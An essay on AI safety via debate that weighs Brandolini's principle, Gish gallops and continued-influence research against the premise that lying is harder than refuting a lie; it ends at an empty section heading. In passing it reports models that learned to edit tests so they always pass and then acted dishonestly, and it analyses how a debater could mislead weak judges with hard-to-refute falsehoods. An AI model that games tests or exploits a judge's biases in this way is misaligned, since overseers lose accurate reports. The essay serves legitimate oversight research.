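# Bullshit asymmetry and misinformation research as evidence against AI safety via debate

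## The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge decides which one won. The judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, is less capable than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), based on the premise that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

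An internet adage and a body of psychological experiments, both from outside AI, suggest the opposite. The adage, popular among scientists who argue with cranks, is that refuting nonsense takes far more effort than producing it. In the experiments, false claims continue to influence people even after they are told the claims are false. Whether either counts against the 2018 premise depends a good deal on what "harder" means.

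### Why have AI systems argue at all

Training a model to do what people want usually relies on people recognising what they want. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how well people can do this. For some tasks, such as labelling an image, a person can demonstrate the task and the system imitates them. For others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can tell whether the system succeeded. Debate is for the remaining tasks, where a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even after seeing it, because the answer is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle.

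*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example. An AI agent is given a fairly open-ended research project in quantitative social science and returns a paper and a codebase. Along the way it makes many decisions that could reasonably have gone differently. It is also supposed to respect unwritten rules, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to tell from the finished product whether the agent followed them.

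Mistakes by the supervisor can also affect what the model learns. Li and colleagues point out that in slightly misconfigured coding environments, models often learn to edit the tests so that they always pass, and that some of those models went on to act dishonestly in settings unrelated to code. There is reason to expect this to get worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

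Debate adds a second system, as capable as the first, which might catch what the reviewer misses if it is rewarded for doing so. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot evaluate a single move by the Go program AlphaZero. But if another copy replies with the best countermove and the two play to the end, the novice only has to see which side has the higher score.

### The game

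In its simplest version the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

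The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The verdict is the reward in training, and the systems improve by playing against copies of themselves, much as AlphaZero did. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect that a model trained to predict human verdicts will judge most of the debates. After training, users can skip the debate and take the answer from step 2.

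*AI Safety via Debate* uses a running example in which someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which the judge hadn't considered, and the judge now favours Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side no longer believes that another statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. In the version in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), the debater defending Alaska has no reply to the point about expedited service, and Bali wins.

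Irving and colleagues picture every possible point and counterpoint as a tree. A debate follows only one path through it, so the judge in this story never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. If both debaters are strong and each has chosen its best line, the result along that path is evidence about the whole tree, which would let a person rule on a question whose full justification is far too long to read. But the outcome can also depend on a single reply. If Bob had not known about expedited passports, Alice would have won on an objection that had a good answer.

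Debaters in this game pick their own answers, and Irving and colleagues hope that training ends with both of them telling the truth. Experiments usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one instead. The reasoning is that if the debater with the correct answer beats any liar, a system trained to play well would end up honest. The terms "honest debater" and "dishonest debater" refer to the answer each side is assigned to defend, so a dishonest debater may still say many true things.

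### What the claim says and how firmly

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

If lies tend to get refuted, and refuted liars tend to lose, then rewarding debaters for winning in effect rewards them for telling the truth. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope for three further things. First, at a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy alone, both would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Second, ordinary training methods would get close to such an equilibrium and stay there. Third, the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. If the claim fails, the same reward could train debaters to mislead the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social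 Scientists* describes a bad case where the best strategy against a weak judge is to exploit the judge's biases and win with convincing but wrong arguments.

The evidence in 2018 was slight. The one formal experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, while both debaters saw the whole image. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% of the time with pixels chosen through debate. That is a large gain, but the debaters could not misreport a pixel. The dishonest debater could mislead only through its choice of pixels, and the honest one could respond by revealing another pixel, which is very different from refuting a false argument in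 English. Irving and colleagues also played an informal version in which human debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and found it extremely difficult to lie. They conceded that someone could accept this for cats and dogs and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions.

Later researchers have restated the claim in ways that are not all equivalent. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, take it to mean that an honest strategy should defeat any dishonest one, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. They separately limit how much computation the honest strategy can require. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, say that truthful arguments should have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. A protocol could meet the computational condition but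 fail the persuasive one if the honest debater had a winning argument that the judge did not believe.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) treats the claim as a hypothesis about debate in the limit of optimal play, and ties it to a rule that the judge must vote against a debater caught in a lie. The claim may hold for some questions but not others. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a system of algebraic equations with choosing a restaurant or comparing two immigration policies, where a compelling lie might defeat the correct answer.

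### The apparent conflict

Brandolini's principle, also known as the bullshit asymmetry principle, holds that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it (Williamson, 2016, *Take the time and effort to correct misinformation*). Taken at face value, this is the opposite of the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Correction studies look at what people believe after a claim has been corrected. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes a typical experiment, in which participants read a news report about a waterworks that shut down after dead fish turned up in the water. The report first blames a company for disposing of toxic chemicals, then retracts this, explaining that no evidence incriminates the company and that it complied with all standards. The researchers then measure how far participants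 still agree that the company did it, or that it should take responsibility. Participants typically still agree to some extent, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, this can happen even when people demonstrably remember the correction. If judges of debates behave the same way, a dishonest debater could lose the exchange over a false statement and still benefit from having made it.

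### Four questions inside "harder"

Brandolini's principle is about effort and the continued influence effect is about belief, yet both seem to contradict the same sentence. That is possible because refuting a lie involves several separate achievements. Irving and colleagues pull two of them apart in passing, when they consider letting each debater read the other's internal computations. This, they write, would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". Carrying the separation through gives four questions:

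- What does it cost to produce a false claim that could win?
- What does it cost the opponent to find the flaw in it?
- What does it cost to show that flaw to a judge who knows less than either debater?
- Does the judge, once shown the flaw, act on it?

An invented debate from Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrates all four. One debater claims that it can reverse the one-way hash function that Bitcoin relies on, which is easy to compute but supposedly infeasible to run backwards. Making this claim takes one sentence and a made-up technical term, "centriphylation". The opponent first objects that centriphylation fails 5% of the time and would need thousands of runs. The first debater replies that its version always works. So far, a judge who knows no cryptography has learned very little. The opponent then supplies a file of test inputs and predicts that the algorithm will fail on at least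 one of them, or fail to finish within an hour. The first debater hands over its code, the code doesn't work, and the opponent wins.

The opponent here only needed a list of inputs on which the algorithm failed, not the faulty line itself, and anyone can understand a failed test. If the false claim had been about the causes of a war, there would have been no test to run, and it would have been much less certain that the opponent could show the flaw or get the judge to act on it.

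The first three questions concern effort, so it makes sense to compare the effort of producing a lie with the combined effort of finding its flaw and showing it. An unfavourable ratio need not defeat the honest debater, who can still make a refutation that takes ten times the effort of the lie, given enough computing power and room in the transcript. The fourth question concerns a probability. If that probability is low, favourable answers to the first three questions may not help, because even an easy, correct refutation does no good if the judge ignores it.

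### Which evidence bears on which question

Brandolini's principle compares the effort of producing a claim with the effort of finding and showing what is wrong with it, but doesn't cover whether the audience then changes its mind. Correction studies measure whether readers act on what they have been told, but not how hard it is to find a flaw, because the experimenters write both the false statement and its retraction. Many of these retractions also do little to show why the claim is false, whereas a debater would normally offer a refutation that does.

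Mathematical work on debate mostly concerns how much work it takes to find the flaw. As Li and colleagues recount, the main obstacle to finding it is the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion, with a faulty step that neither debater can feasibly locate. This research also addresses how much work it takes to show a flaw, by counting the human judgements a protocol needs. It offers much less on whether the judge acts correctly, because it models human judgement as a black box that returns an answer when queried. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow the box to be noisy, but leave questions that people systematically get wrong for future work.

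Experiments with actual judges help fill that gap. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded what judges believed before and after reading a debate between two copies of one model. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues unopposed for an assigned answer. The design tests whether judges move towards the truth, but when a judge stays wrong, it cannot fully distinguish between an honest debater who failed to expose the flaw and a judge who saw the flaw but didn't act on it.

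Research on AI persuasion also bears on whether the listener acts, though the persuader in these studies usually has no opponent. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) compared AI systems arguing for conspiracy theories with AI systems arguing against them, and measured how far people's beliefs moved in each direction. This is relevant to debate because, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) observes, using a second model to counter a deceptive one works only if deceptive content can be countered.

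Experiments on AI critics address how much effort it takes to find an error and show it to others, which is a great deal according to Brandolini's principle. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker judge scores a stronger model's answer to a problem, either alone or with a critic's argument. If AI critics can find real errors and explain them to such a judge with little effort, then Brandolini's principle, which is about human refuters, may be a poor guide to how hard refutation is in a debate between AIs.

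## The case that refuting nonsense costs more than producing it

Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, posted his principle on Twitter in January 2013, after reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and then watching the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi face the journalist Marco Travaglio on a television talk show. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat had made the same complaint in 1845, when he wrote that his opponents could put forward a half-truth in a few words, while he needed long, dry dissertations to show that it was incomplete.

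The argument against debate is that if the honest debater needs ten sentences to refute one of its opponent's, and both get the same number of sentences, the dishonest debater can always say more than the honest one can answer.

Williamson applied the principle to his own field. He coordinated Britain's research programme on ocean acidification, in which around 100 researchers produced about 250 peer-reviewed papers. In April 2016 James Delingpole wrote in *The Spectator*, a British magazine, that marine life had nothing to fear from acidification and that a few hours' basic research could have settled the question. Comparing those 250 papers with one article exaggerates the effort needed to refute it, because nobody wrote them to answer Delingpole. What Williamson did next is a better measure of that effort.

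In August Williamson complained to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which regulates many British newspapers and magazines. He disputed the article point by point, from the date of a chart to the prospects for marine life. *The Spectator* replied that much of this was opinion or a matter of scientific debate. IPSO rejected the complaint in *08168-16 Williamson v The Spectator* (2017), explaining that its committee's role "is not to make findings of fact". An appeal also failed, according to Williamson and Sloan's *Press complaints process is ‘exercise in futility’ for scientists* (2017). Eight months after the article appeared, Williamson had not won a correction. The case differs from an AI debate, in which the judge has to pick a winner, because IPSO never ruled on the science.

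### Why a refutation takes longer

A speaker can make a claim without evidence, but an honest opponent usually needs evidence to show that it is false. Peng and Grimmelmann (2024) point out in *Rescuing Counterspeech* that fake news is cheap to produce because its makers skip the reporting that good journalism requires, and that generative AI has made it even cheaper.

The anthropologist Eugenie Scott (1994), in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, gives an example from public debates about evolution. A creationist mentions in one sentence that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionary biologist, has said that the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The opponent then has to explain that Gould was talking about the pace of evolution, not whether it happened, and that a scientific conclusion doesn't become true because a famous scientist holds it. Many listeners will need some basic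 biology to follow any of this.

The physicist Terry Sloan had a similar experience with a newspaper column claiming that adjustments to global temperature records went "invariably in one direction". His graph of the adjustments showed that roughly half went up and half down. IPSO allowed the phrase as hyperbole.

How much work a refutation takes also depends on what it has to establish. Proving that attractive parents are no more likely than other parents to have daughters would be very hard, but showing that a particular study gives no good reason to think they are is much easier. An honest debater can often just show that the evidence is inadequate, which narrows the gap in effort between refuting a claim and making it, though a judge may not accept "you haven't shown this" as an answer to a confident claim.

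### Speakers who do not care what is true

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to steer people away from it, while a bullshitter cares only whether a statement serves the purpose at hand, so some of what a bullshitter says may well be true.

Refuting nonsense takes more work when a bullshitter can abandon a position as soon as someone refutes it. *The Dark Arts* is a dialogue with a competitor who had won every debate that year in public forum, a two-against-two format of competitive debate. In one round, the competitor had to argue that the US government should forgive all student loans. The opponents brought up the Bennett hypothesis, which holds that tuition fees rise when the government subsidises students. Their point was sound, but it didn't help them, because the competitor agreed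 that subsidies had been a mistake and argued that the students they had harmed now needed rescuing. By the competitor's own account, the case contained no facts and no outright lies.

Someone who doesn't care about the truth can also refute things with little effort. When opponents in another exchange produced published evidence, the competitor called its author an "internet blogger" and moved on. So the extra work falls on whoever is trying to be accurate, which in an AI debate is supposed to be the honest debater. Irving and colleagues framed their claim in terms of lying, but a system whose reward depends only on the verdict is arguably closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter, since it has no reason to keep track of the truth except when that helps it win.

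### The Gish gallop

Scott, who led the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), coined the term "Gish gallop" in 1994. She named it after Duane Gish, a biochemist at the Institute for Creation Research who debated evolution in front of live audiences. NCSE quotes her later definition, in which a debater presents so much information, accurate or not, that the opponent can't possibly refute it in the time available. In the debates she had in mind, the creationist could talk for 45 minutes or an hour without interruption.

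Answering only a few of the claims may not help much. Scott describes a "Yeah, but..." reaction, where listeners accept that the creationist was wrong about radiometric dating but then ask why nobody addressed polonium halos.

Trott (1994), in *Debating the ICR's Duane Gish*, describes one of these events from the audience. In March 1994 Gish debated the astronomer Carlson Chambliss at Kutztown University in Pennsylvania. Chambliss spent much of his opening hour attacking the physics of Henry Morris, the president of Gish's institute. Gish replied that the debate wasn't about Morris's beliefs, and that the question was how things had formed, not when. This made most of Chambliss's hour irrelevant. Gish then challenged him to explain how a butterfly could have evolved. Chambliss declined because it wasn't his field, and answered very few of Gish's other claims.

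It is hard to say how much of Chambliss's loss was due to the effort that refutation takes. Most of the audience had come from local churches, Gish was funny and well rehearsed, and Chambliss's slides were unreadable from the front row. Chambliss might have lost even with unlimited time. Scott thought the format was a large part of the problem. She was willing to appear with creationists on radio, where she could interrupt, and she proposed debates on a few narrow topics, with ten minutes for a claim, five for a rebuttal and two for a reply. The institute turned this format down whenever anyone offered it.

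*The Dark Arts* gives a shorter example, from a debate on whether the United States should increase its military presence in the Arctic. In ten seconds, a competitor argued that Russia's Kinzhal missiles, with a range of roughly 1,000 miles, can't reach the United States from the Russian mainland but could from the Arctic, so losing the Arctic would expose the country to a nuclear first strike. To answer properly, the opponents would have to explain that the United States also keeps nuclear weapons on submarines and aircraft, that an attacker would need to find and destroy all of them at once, and that Russian doctrine gives Russia little reason to try. The competitor estimated that this would take up their entire speech.

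The competitor also listed conditions under which the trick fails: when the opponents know the subject, when someone can check a prediction, when the judge knows which experts to trust, or when the judge already has strong opinions. Two copies of the same AI model know the same things, so a dishonest debater can't count on its opponent's ignorance. But the competitor thought that even an expert would struggle to persuade the judge in a reasonable time. In the Arctic round, the opponents quickly found a sound objection, that the scenario relied on too many ridiculous assumptions, but the judge didn't act on it and they lost.

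### Thirty claims and three refutations

Suppose each side has 300 seconds to speak, and a false claim takes 10 seconds to state and 100 seconds to refute. The dishonest debater can make 30 false claims, and the honest debater can refute only 3 of them, leaving 27 unanswered.

A longer debate doesn't help, because nine in ten claims go unanswered whatever the time limit. If each debater has 600 seconds, one can make 60 claims and the other can refute 6, which leaves 54 unanswered.

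To get the general condition, let *S* be the time the dishonest debater has and *R* the time the honest debater has. Let *c* be the time it takes to state a claim and *r* the time it takes to refute one. There are then *S*/*c* claims and room for *R*/*r* refutations. The refuter keeps up if

*R*/*r* ≥ *S*/*c*, or equivalently *R*/*S* ≥ *r*/*c*.

With equal time, the honest debater can keep up only if refuting a claim takes no longer than stating it. If refuting takes ten times as long, the honest debater needs ten times as much time, or 3,000 seconds to answer 300 seconds of nonsense, even if it spends no time on its own case. If it has only 300 seconds and uses 100 of them to explain why its answer is right, it can refute only two claims.

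If several claims share a false premise, one refutation can dispose of all of them. When a refutation takes ten times as long as a claim, a refuter with equal time can keep up if each refutation disposes of ten claims on average. A skilled Gish galloper would prevent this by choosing unrelated claims.

Preparation helps too, because a debater can find flaws beforehand and use speaking time only to show them. If finding the flaw takes 70 of the 100 seconds each refutation needs, a prepared debater can make 10 refutations instead of 3. Trott recommended something like this to Gish's future opponents. Gish had debated more than 300 times and gave much the same presentation each time, so anyone who read the transcripts could prepare. Still, 20 of the 30 claims would go unrefuted, and an AI debater could invent new ones for every debate.

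The example also assumes that every unanswered claim counts in the dishonest debater's favour. If a debater lost once a single falsehood was exposed, the honest debater would need only one of the three refutations to win.

Training could make the ratio worse than it is among people. A dishonest debater trained over many games against a strong opponent would in effect test which kinds of nonsense are hardest to answer, which most people who talk nonsense haven't done. It would tend to settle on claims where *r* is large and *c* is small.

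### What the measurements show

Brandolini's tenfold ratio is an adage that he did not measure. Testing it would require timing both the production of false claims and their refutation. Research on fact-checking mostly studies the work of refuting, or measures how many claims get an answer and how long the answers take to appear.

Some anecdotes give times for both producing and refuting misinformation. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, said it took him three days to check a YouTube video about COVID-19 that a pineapple importer had made in 15 minutes. Assuming eight-hour days, checking the video took nearly a hundred times as long as making it. But the video contained many claims, and Yates's three days included transcribing interviews with experts and writing an enjoyable article. A debater could skip much of that work.

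*Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues, 2023) gives a better idea of where the time goes, based on interviews with eight members of fact-checking teams at two British organisations. Before looking for evidence, the checkers have to find claims worth checking, choose among them and decide what each one means. For example, one writer had written that vaccines can't stop the coronavirus spreading. This is true if it means that some vaccinated people still pass on the virus, and false if it means that vaccination makes no difference, so the team had to work out from the rest of the article which she meant. The checkers then search through sources and often call experts. Editors said that this effort limits how many claims they can take on each day.

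Other checks are quick. One of the same fact-checkers heard on television that 90% of people in hospital with COVID were unvaccinated, and already knew from earlier work that the figure was about 36%. *Specious Sites* (2023) says that checking a story takes hours, but *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) found that volunteers' checking times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one. The fast cluster probably consisted of claims people could judge by common sense, such as a report of a shark swimming on a Houston freeway. Mathematicians can often dismiss a claimed proof of a famous problem in far less time than it took to write.

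I expect any single ratio to hide this spread. There is also a selection effect, because most nonsense goes unrefuted and fact-checkers work on the claims that catch on, which may be harder to refute than average. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to nonsense in general, but perhaps a reasonable guide to a dishonest debater that picks its claims carefully.

The figures on coverage and delay are more solid. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) searched for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumours that circulated on Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections, and found them for 63. The median fact-check came out four days after the rumour first appeared, and on average 79% of the posts spreading a rumour were already online by then. Even among the 26 rumours that spread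 fastest on their first day, 12 never got a fact-check.

This fits Brandolini's picture of refuters who can't keep up. It doesn't show that each refutation took a lot of work, because the four days include the time before anyone noticed the rumour or decided to check it. A debater hears its opponent's claim immediately and already knows it has to respond.

*Hoaxy* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2016) collected about three months of tweets and found roughly 1.29 million linking to fake news sites and 155,000 linking to fact-checking sites. This ratio of about eight to one doesn't directly confirm that refuting nonsense takes more effort than producing it, because the study tracked 71 fake news sites and only six fact-checkers. Per site, the fact-checkers received more tweets, around 26,000 against 18,000. *Hoaxy* also found that the sharing of fact-checks trailed the sharing of fake news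 by about 13 hours, but this again measures delay, not effort.

There are few professional fact-checking projects, and their number has started to fall. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects worldwide, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped publishing.

Volunteers can share the work of refuting misinformation, as they do on X's Community Notes, where users write corrections and rate each other's. Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies in *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* and found that volunteers are faster and cover more posts, while people generally trust professionals more. However, many volunteer notes are never published because too few raters with differing viewpoints support them. One study that compared the two systems directly found no significant difference in how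 much they reduced misinformation. Producing more refutations therefore doesn't guarantee that more of them work, even if AI could make them easier to produce.

People often cite the claim that vaccines cause autism as the classic example of Brandolini's principle. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield published a fraudulent paper linking autism to the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Researchers spent years investigating and found no link, the journal retracted the paper, and Wakefield lost his medical licence. In September 2015 Donald Trump, then running for the Republican presidential nomination, said in a televised debate that a child had a vaccine, fell ill with a fever a week later and "now is autistic". *Countering False Beliefs* (2017) uses the episode to illustrate how a false belief can survive being repeatedly disproved.

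A fraudulent medical paper takes more work to produce than a rumour, but refuting it still takes far more. By 2015 scientists had already found the flaw and shown it publicly, at great expense, but the claim persisted. It is not obvious that spending ten times as much on refuting it would have changed that.

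## The case that refuted claims keep their influence

Even a refutation that takes no effort to produce can fail if the judge accepts it but keeps reasoning as if the lie were true. Psychologists have found something close to this since 1988, when Wilkes and Leatherbarrow ran the first experiments on the continued influence effect.

The classic experiments measure the influence of retracted claims in a way that suits the question about debate fairly well. They ask people to explain an event and count how often a retracted claim appears in the explanation. A debate judge likewise draws conclusions from everything both debaters said, then votes on an answer rather than on individual claims.

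### The warehouse fire

Later researchers have often reused a story that Johnson and Seifert published in 1994. Participants read 15 short messages about a fire in a stationery warehouse. The first five give general information about the fire. Message 6 suggests that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. What comes next depends on the group:

- People in the no-correction group learn at message 13 that the injured firefighters have left hospital.
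- People in the correction group learn at message 13 that the closet was empty before the fire.
- People in the alternative-explanation group also learn that the closet was empty, and message 14 then points to arson.

Everyone then answers questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" and "Why did the fire spread so quickly?", which don't mention paint or cylinders. An answer scores one point if it states or strongly implies that the paint and cylinders contributed. Saying that the shop was full of flammable things scores nothing. Finally, participants answer factual questions about the story and say what they remember of message 13.

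Johnson and Seifert found that the correction alone did not significantly reduce references to the paint and cylinders, although 95% of the people who received it could recall it. References fell substantially only when the messages also offered arson as another cause.

*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* repeated the experiment online four times, with 476 people in total. The correction alone significantly reduced references to the false cause in two of the four experiments, and never came close to eliminating them. When asked, only just over half the participants reported the correction, though many of the others may have remembered it without realising the question was about it.

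Participants might mention the cylinders without believing they were there. An empty closet doesn't explain explosions, so a participant who has to suggest a cause may have nothing else to offer. Two of the four experiments partly address this objection. In these, participants divided ten points among four possible causes instead of writing answers. One of the causes was plausible but never raised in the story, such as chemicals in photocopiers. Participants who had read the correction still gave points to the gas cylinders.

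The last two experiments added a group that never saw message 6. These people read about the paint and cylinders only in the correction, which said that a closet reportedly containing them had been empty. This group referred to the false cause about as often as people who had read the original claim and then its correction.

### Why people go on using a claim they know is false

One explanation is that the correction leaves a gap in the mental model of the event that readers build as they read. The gas cylinders explained the explosions, and without them the explosions have no cause, so readers keep a discredited explanation rather than have none. A related explanation is that readers take in the correction but never properly connect it to the earlier claim, so their model doesn't change much. A third is that people store both the claim and the correction in memory, but the claim comes to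 mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort.

There is good evidence that a correction works better when it offers an alternative cause to fill the gap left by the false claim. In an experiment in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, people who read a vague correction with no alternative cause referred to the false claim as often as people who read no correction. When the vague correction came with an alternative cause, the average score for these references fell by about 2.5 points. A direct correction with no alternative cause lowered it by about 1.9 points.

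Hey and colleagues designed their experiment with 435 people to test whether refuted claims keep their influence because people fail to update their mental model of the events or because their memory fails. In their waterworks story, either a credible journalist or a blogger with little credibility accused the company, and another journalist or blogger retracted the accusation. Some participants learned how credible each source was just before reading what it said, and others learned this afterwards but well before the final questions. If the failure happens when people search their memories for an answer, learning late that the accuser was unreliable should still reduce the accusation's influence, but it made no difference. Among people who knew in advance, a credible accuser strengthened the accusation's continued influence and a credible retractor weakened it.

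Hey and colleagues also asked participants how they understood the event right after the retraction. Their answers had a correlation of 0.57 with how far they later agreed with the accusation. Some correlation is unsurprising, since both sets of questions cover similar things, so the timing result is more convincing. The measured understanding also didn't account for all of the retractor's effect, which suggests that incomplete updating is only part of the explanation.

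Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tracked the eye movements of 74 students reading 12 pairs of short news passages to see how they responded to corrections. In one pair, the first passage says someone lit a bushfire deliberately. Depending on the condition, the second passage does not correct this, says lightning started the fire, or reminds readers of the arson report before saying it was lightning. The students then answered questions such as whether it would be lawful to punish someone for the fire. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more reliance on the original cause, they averaged 0.70 without a retraction, 0.55 with one, and 0.49 with a retraction and a reminder.

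The students spent longer on passages containing a retraction than the extra length would explain, and less time on the details around it. So they noticed the correction and put some work into it, and their continued reliance on the retracted claim is hard to explain by simple inattention.

Wong and colleagues found no link between working memory and reliance on the retracted cause, and they count this against the idea that people fail to integrate the correction. If integration were the difficulty, people who can hold more in mind should rely on the retracted cause less. But this is weak evidence, because the working-memory tests were unreliable (scores on the two halves of a test correlated only weakly) and could easily have missed a real relationship.

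The reminders increased students' recall of the arson claim from 53% to 65%, but students relied on the claim less. Students also recalled the retraction 53% of the time with a reminder, compared with 32% without one. A falsehood can therefore be easy to remember without being influential, provided that people remember it together with its correction.

On balance, the recent evidence favours incomplete updating, though failures of memory probably contribute. The main finding that incomplete updating can't explain is from the warehouse readers who met the false cause only in its correction, and so had no earlier model to update. The distinction matters for debate because a judge can reread the transcript to recover a forgotten refutation, but rereading won't fill a gap that the refutation left in the judge's understanding.

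### How much influence remains

In misinformation studies, corrections usually reduce belief in a false claim, but usually not to the level seen in people who never heard it.

Suppose people rate a company's guilt from 0 to 100. The average rating is 20 among those who never read the accusation, 80 among those who read it without a retraction, and 50 among those who read both. The correction effect is the drop from 80 to 50, and the persistence effect is the remaining distance from 50 to 20. Both are 30 points, so the retraction removed half of the accusation's influence and half remained.

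To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide such differences by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The result is called *d*, so a *d* of 0.5 means two groups differ by half a standard deviation.

*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples totaling 6,878 participants. The false claims initially had a very large effect, with *d* between 2.41 and 3.08. Corrections had an effect of 1.14 to 1.33, and the false claims' remaining influence after correction was 0.75 to 1.06.

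Dividing the effect that remained after correction by the initial effect gives a surviving share of 24% to 44%. Subtracting the correction effect from the initial effect instead implies that 45% to 63% survived. The two calculations would agree if all the effects came from one group of people answering one set of questions, but these are averages over different comparisons. I take these as evidence that a substantial part of the influence survived, but I wouldn't put much weight on any particular percentage.

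A second meta-analysis, Walter and Tukachinsky's (2019) *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, found much less remaining influence. It combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and estimated a correlation of −0.05, which is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.1 and at most a seventh of the 2017 estimate. The result was barely statistically significant. Both reviews conclude that corrections don't entirely remove the influence of false claims, but the large gap between their estimates means that the average depends heavily on which experiments the reviewers include and how they compare them.

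How well corrections work also depends on the kind of claim. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found an average correlation of 0.35 between receiving a correction and believing the false claim less. It was 0.48 for claims experimenters had made up, but only 0.14 for claims already circulating in the real world. Debates could involve either kind. A lie about what a new piece of code does resembles the made-up claims, while a lie about immigration may build on something the judge already believes.

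In the abstract of their 2023 meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracín reported that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were, on average, not successful. The average effect was a *d* of 0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but they calculated it by averaging correction effects, counted as positive, with persistence effects, counted as negative. In the example of the accused company, this method would average +30 and −30 to get zero, even though the correction removed half of the accusation's influence.

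Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to someone who hopes to lose ten pounds, loses five, and hears that the diet had no effect. He separated the two kinds of result and found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of 0.39. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same criticism and estimated that 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis took it to mean that corrections do little or nothing. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a review, cites the meta-analysis as showing that efforts to debunk claims about COVID-19 and climate change were unsuccessful overall.

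Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the averaging because they wanted to weigh correction against persistence and only 28% of the experiments had measured both. They also counted six of the 52 citing papers as making the mistake, where Butler and colleagues had counted 18. But they agree that an average of zero means as much persistence as correction, and that corrections have an effect, which they estimate at 0.39. The two groups therefore disagree little about what the data show.

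Their reply describes a pattern in the published results which suggests that researchers who study corrections tend not to publish the ones that fail, while researchers who study persistence tend not to publish cases where little influence remained. Both averages are therefore probably too high. Simmons advises against citing even his own separated figures, because they mix very different experiments, some of which may be flawed. It seems safer to trust the direction of these effects than their size.

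Some experiments don't find the effect. The three experiments in *Did he or didn’t he?* tested whether a retracted claim about a person still affects what people think of them, and their combined results were inconclusive. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2021) had 403 Dutch speakers read either that a fictional German hospital had the best COVID recovery rates in Western Europe or that it had the worst death rates. After a correction, both groups thought less of the hospital than they had before reading anything. This shift was in the direction of the false bad news but against the direction of the false good news, so the average continued influence was close to zero. Perhaps appearing in a false story was enough to make the hospital look worse.

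The effects of corrections also fade. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that fact-checks changed people's beliefs immediately, but that most of the change disappeared within two weeks unless people received reminders. A judge who rules straight after the debate would avoid this problem.

### Repetition and backfire

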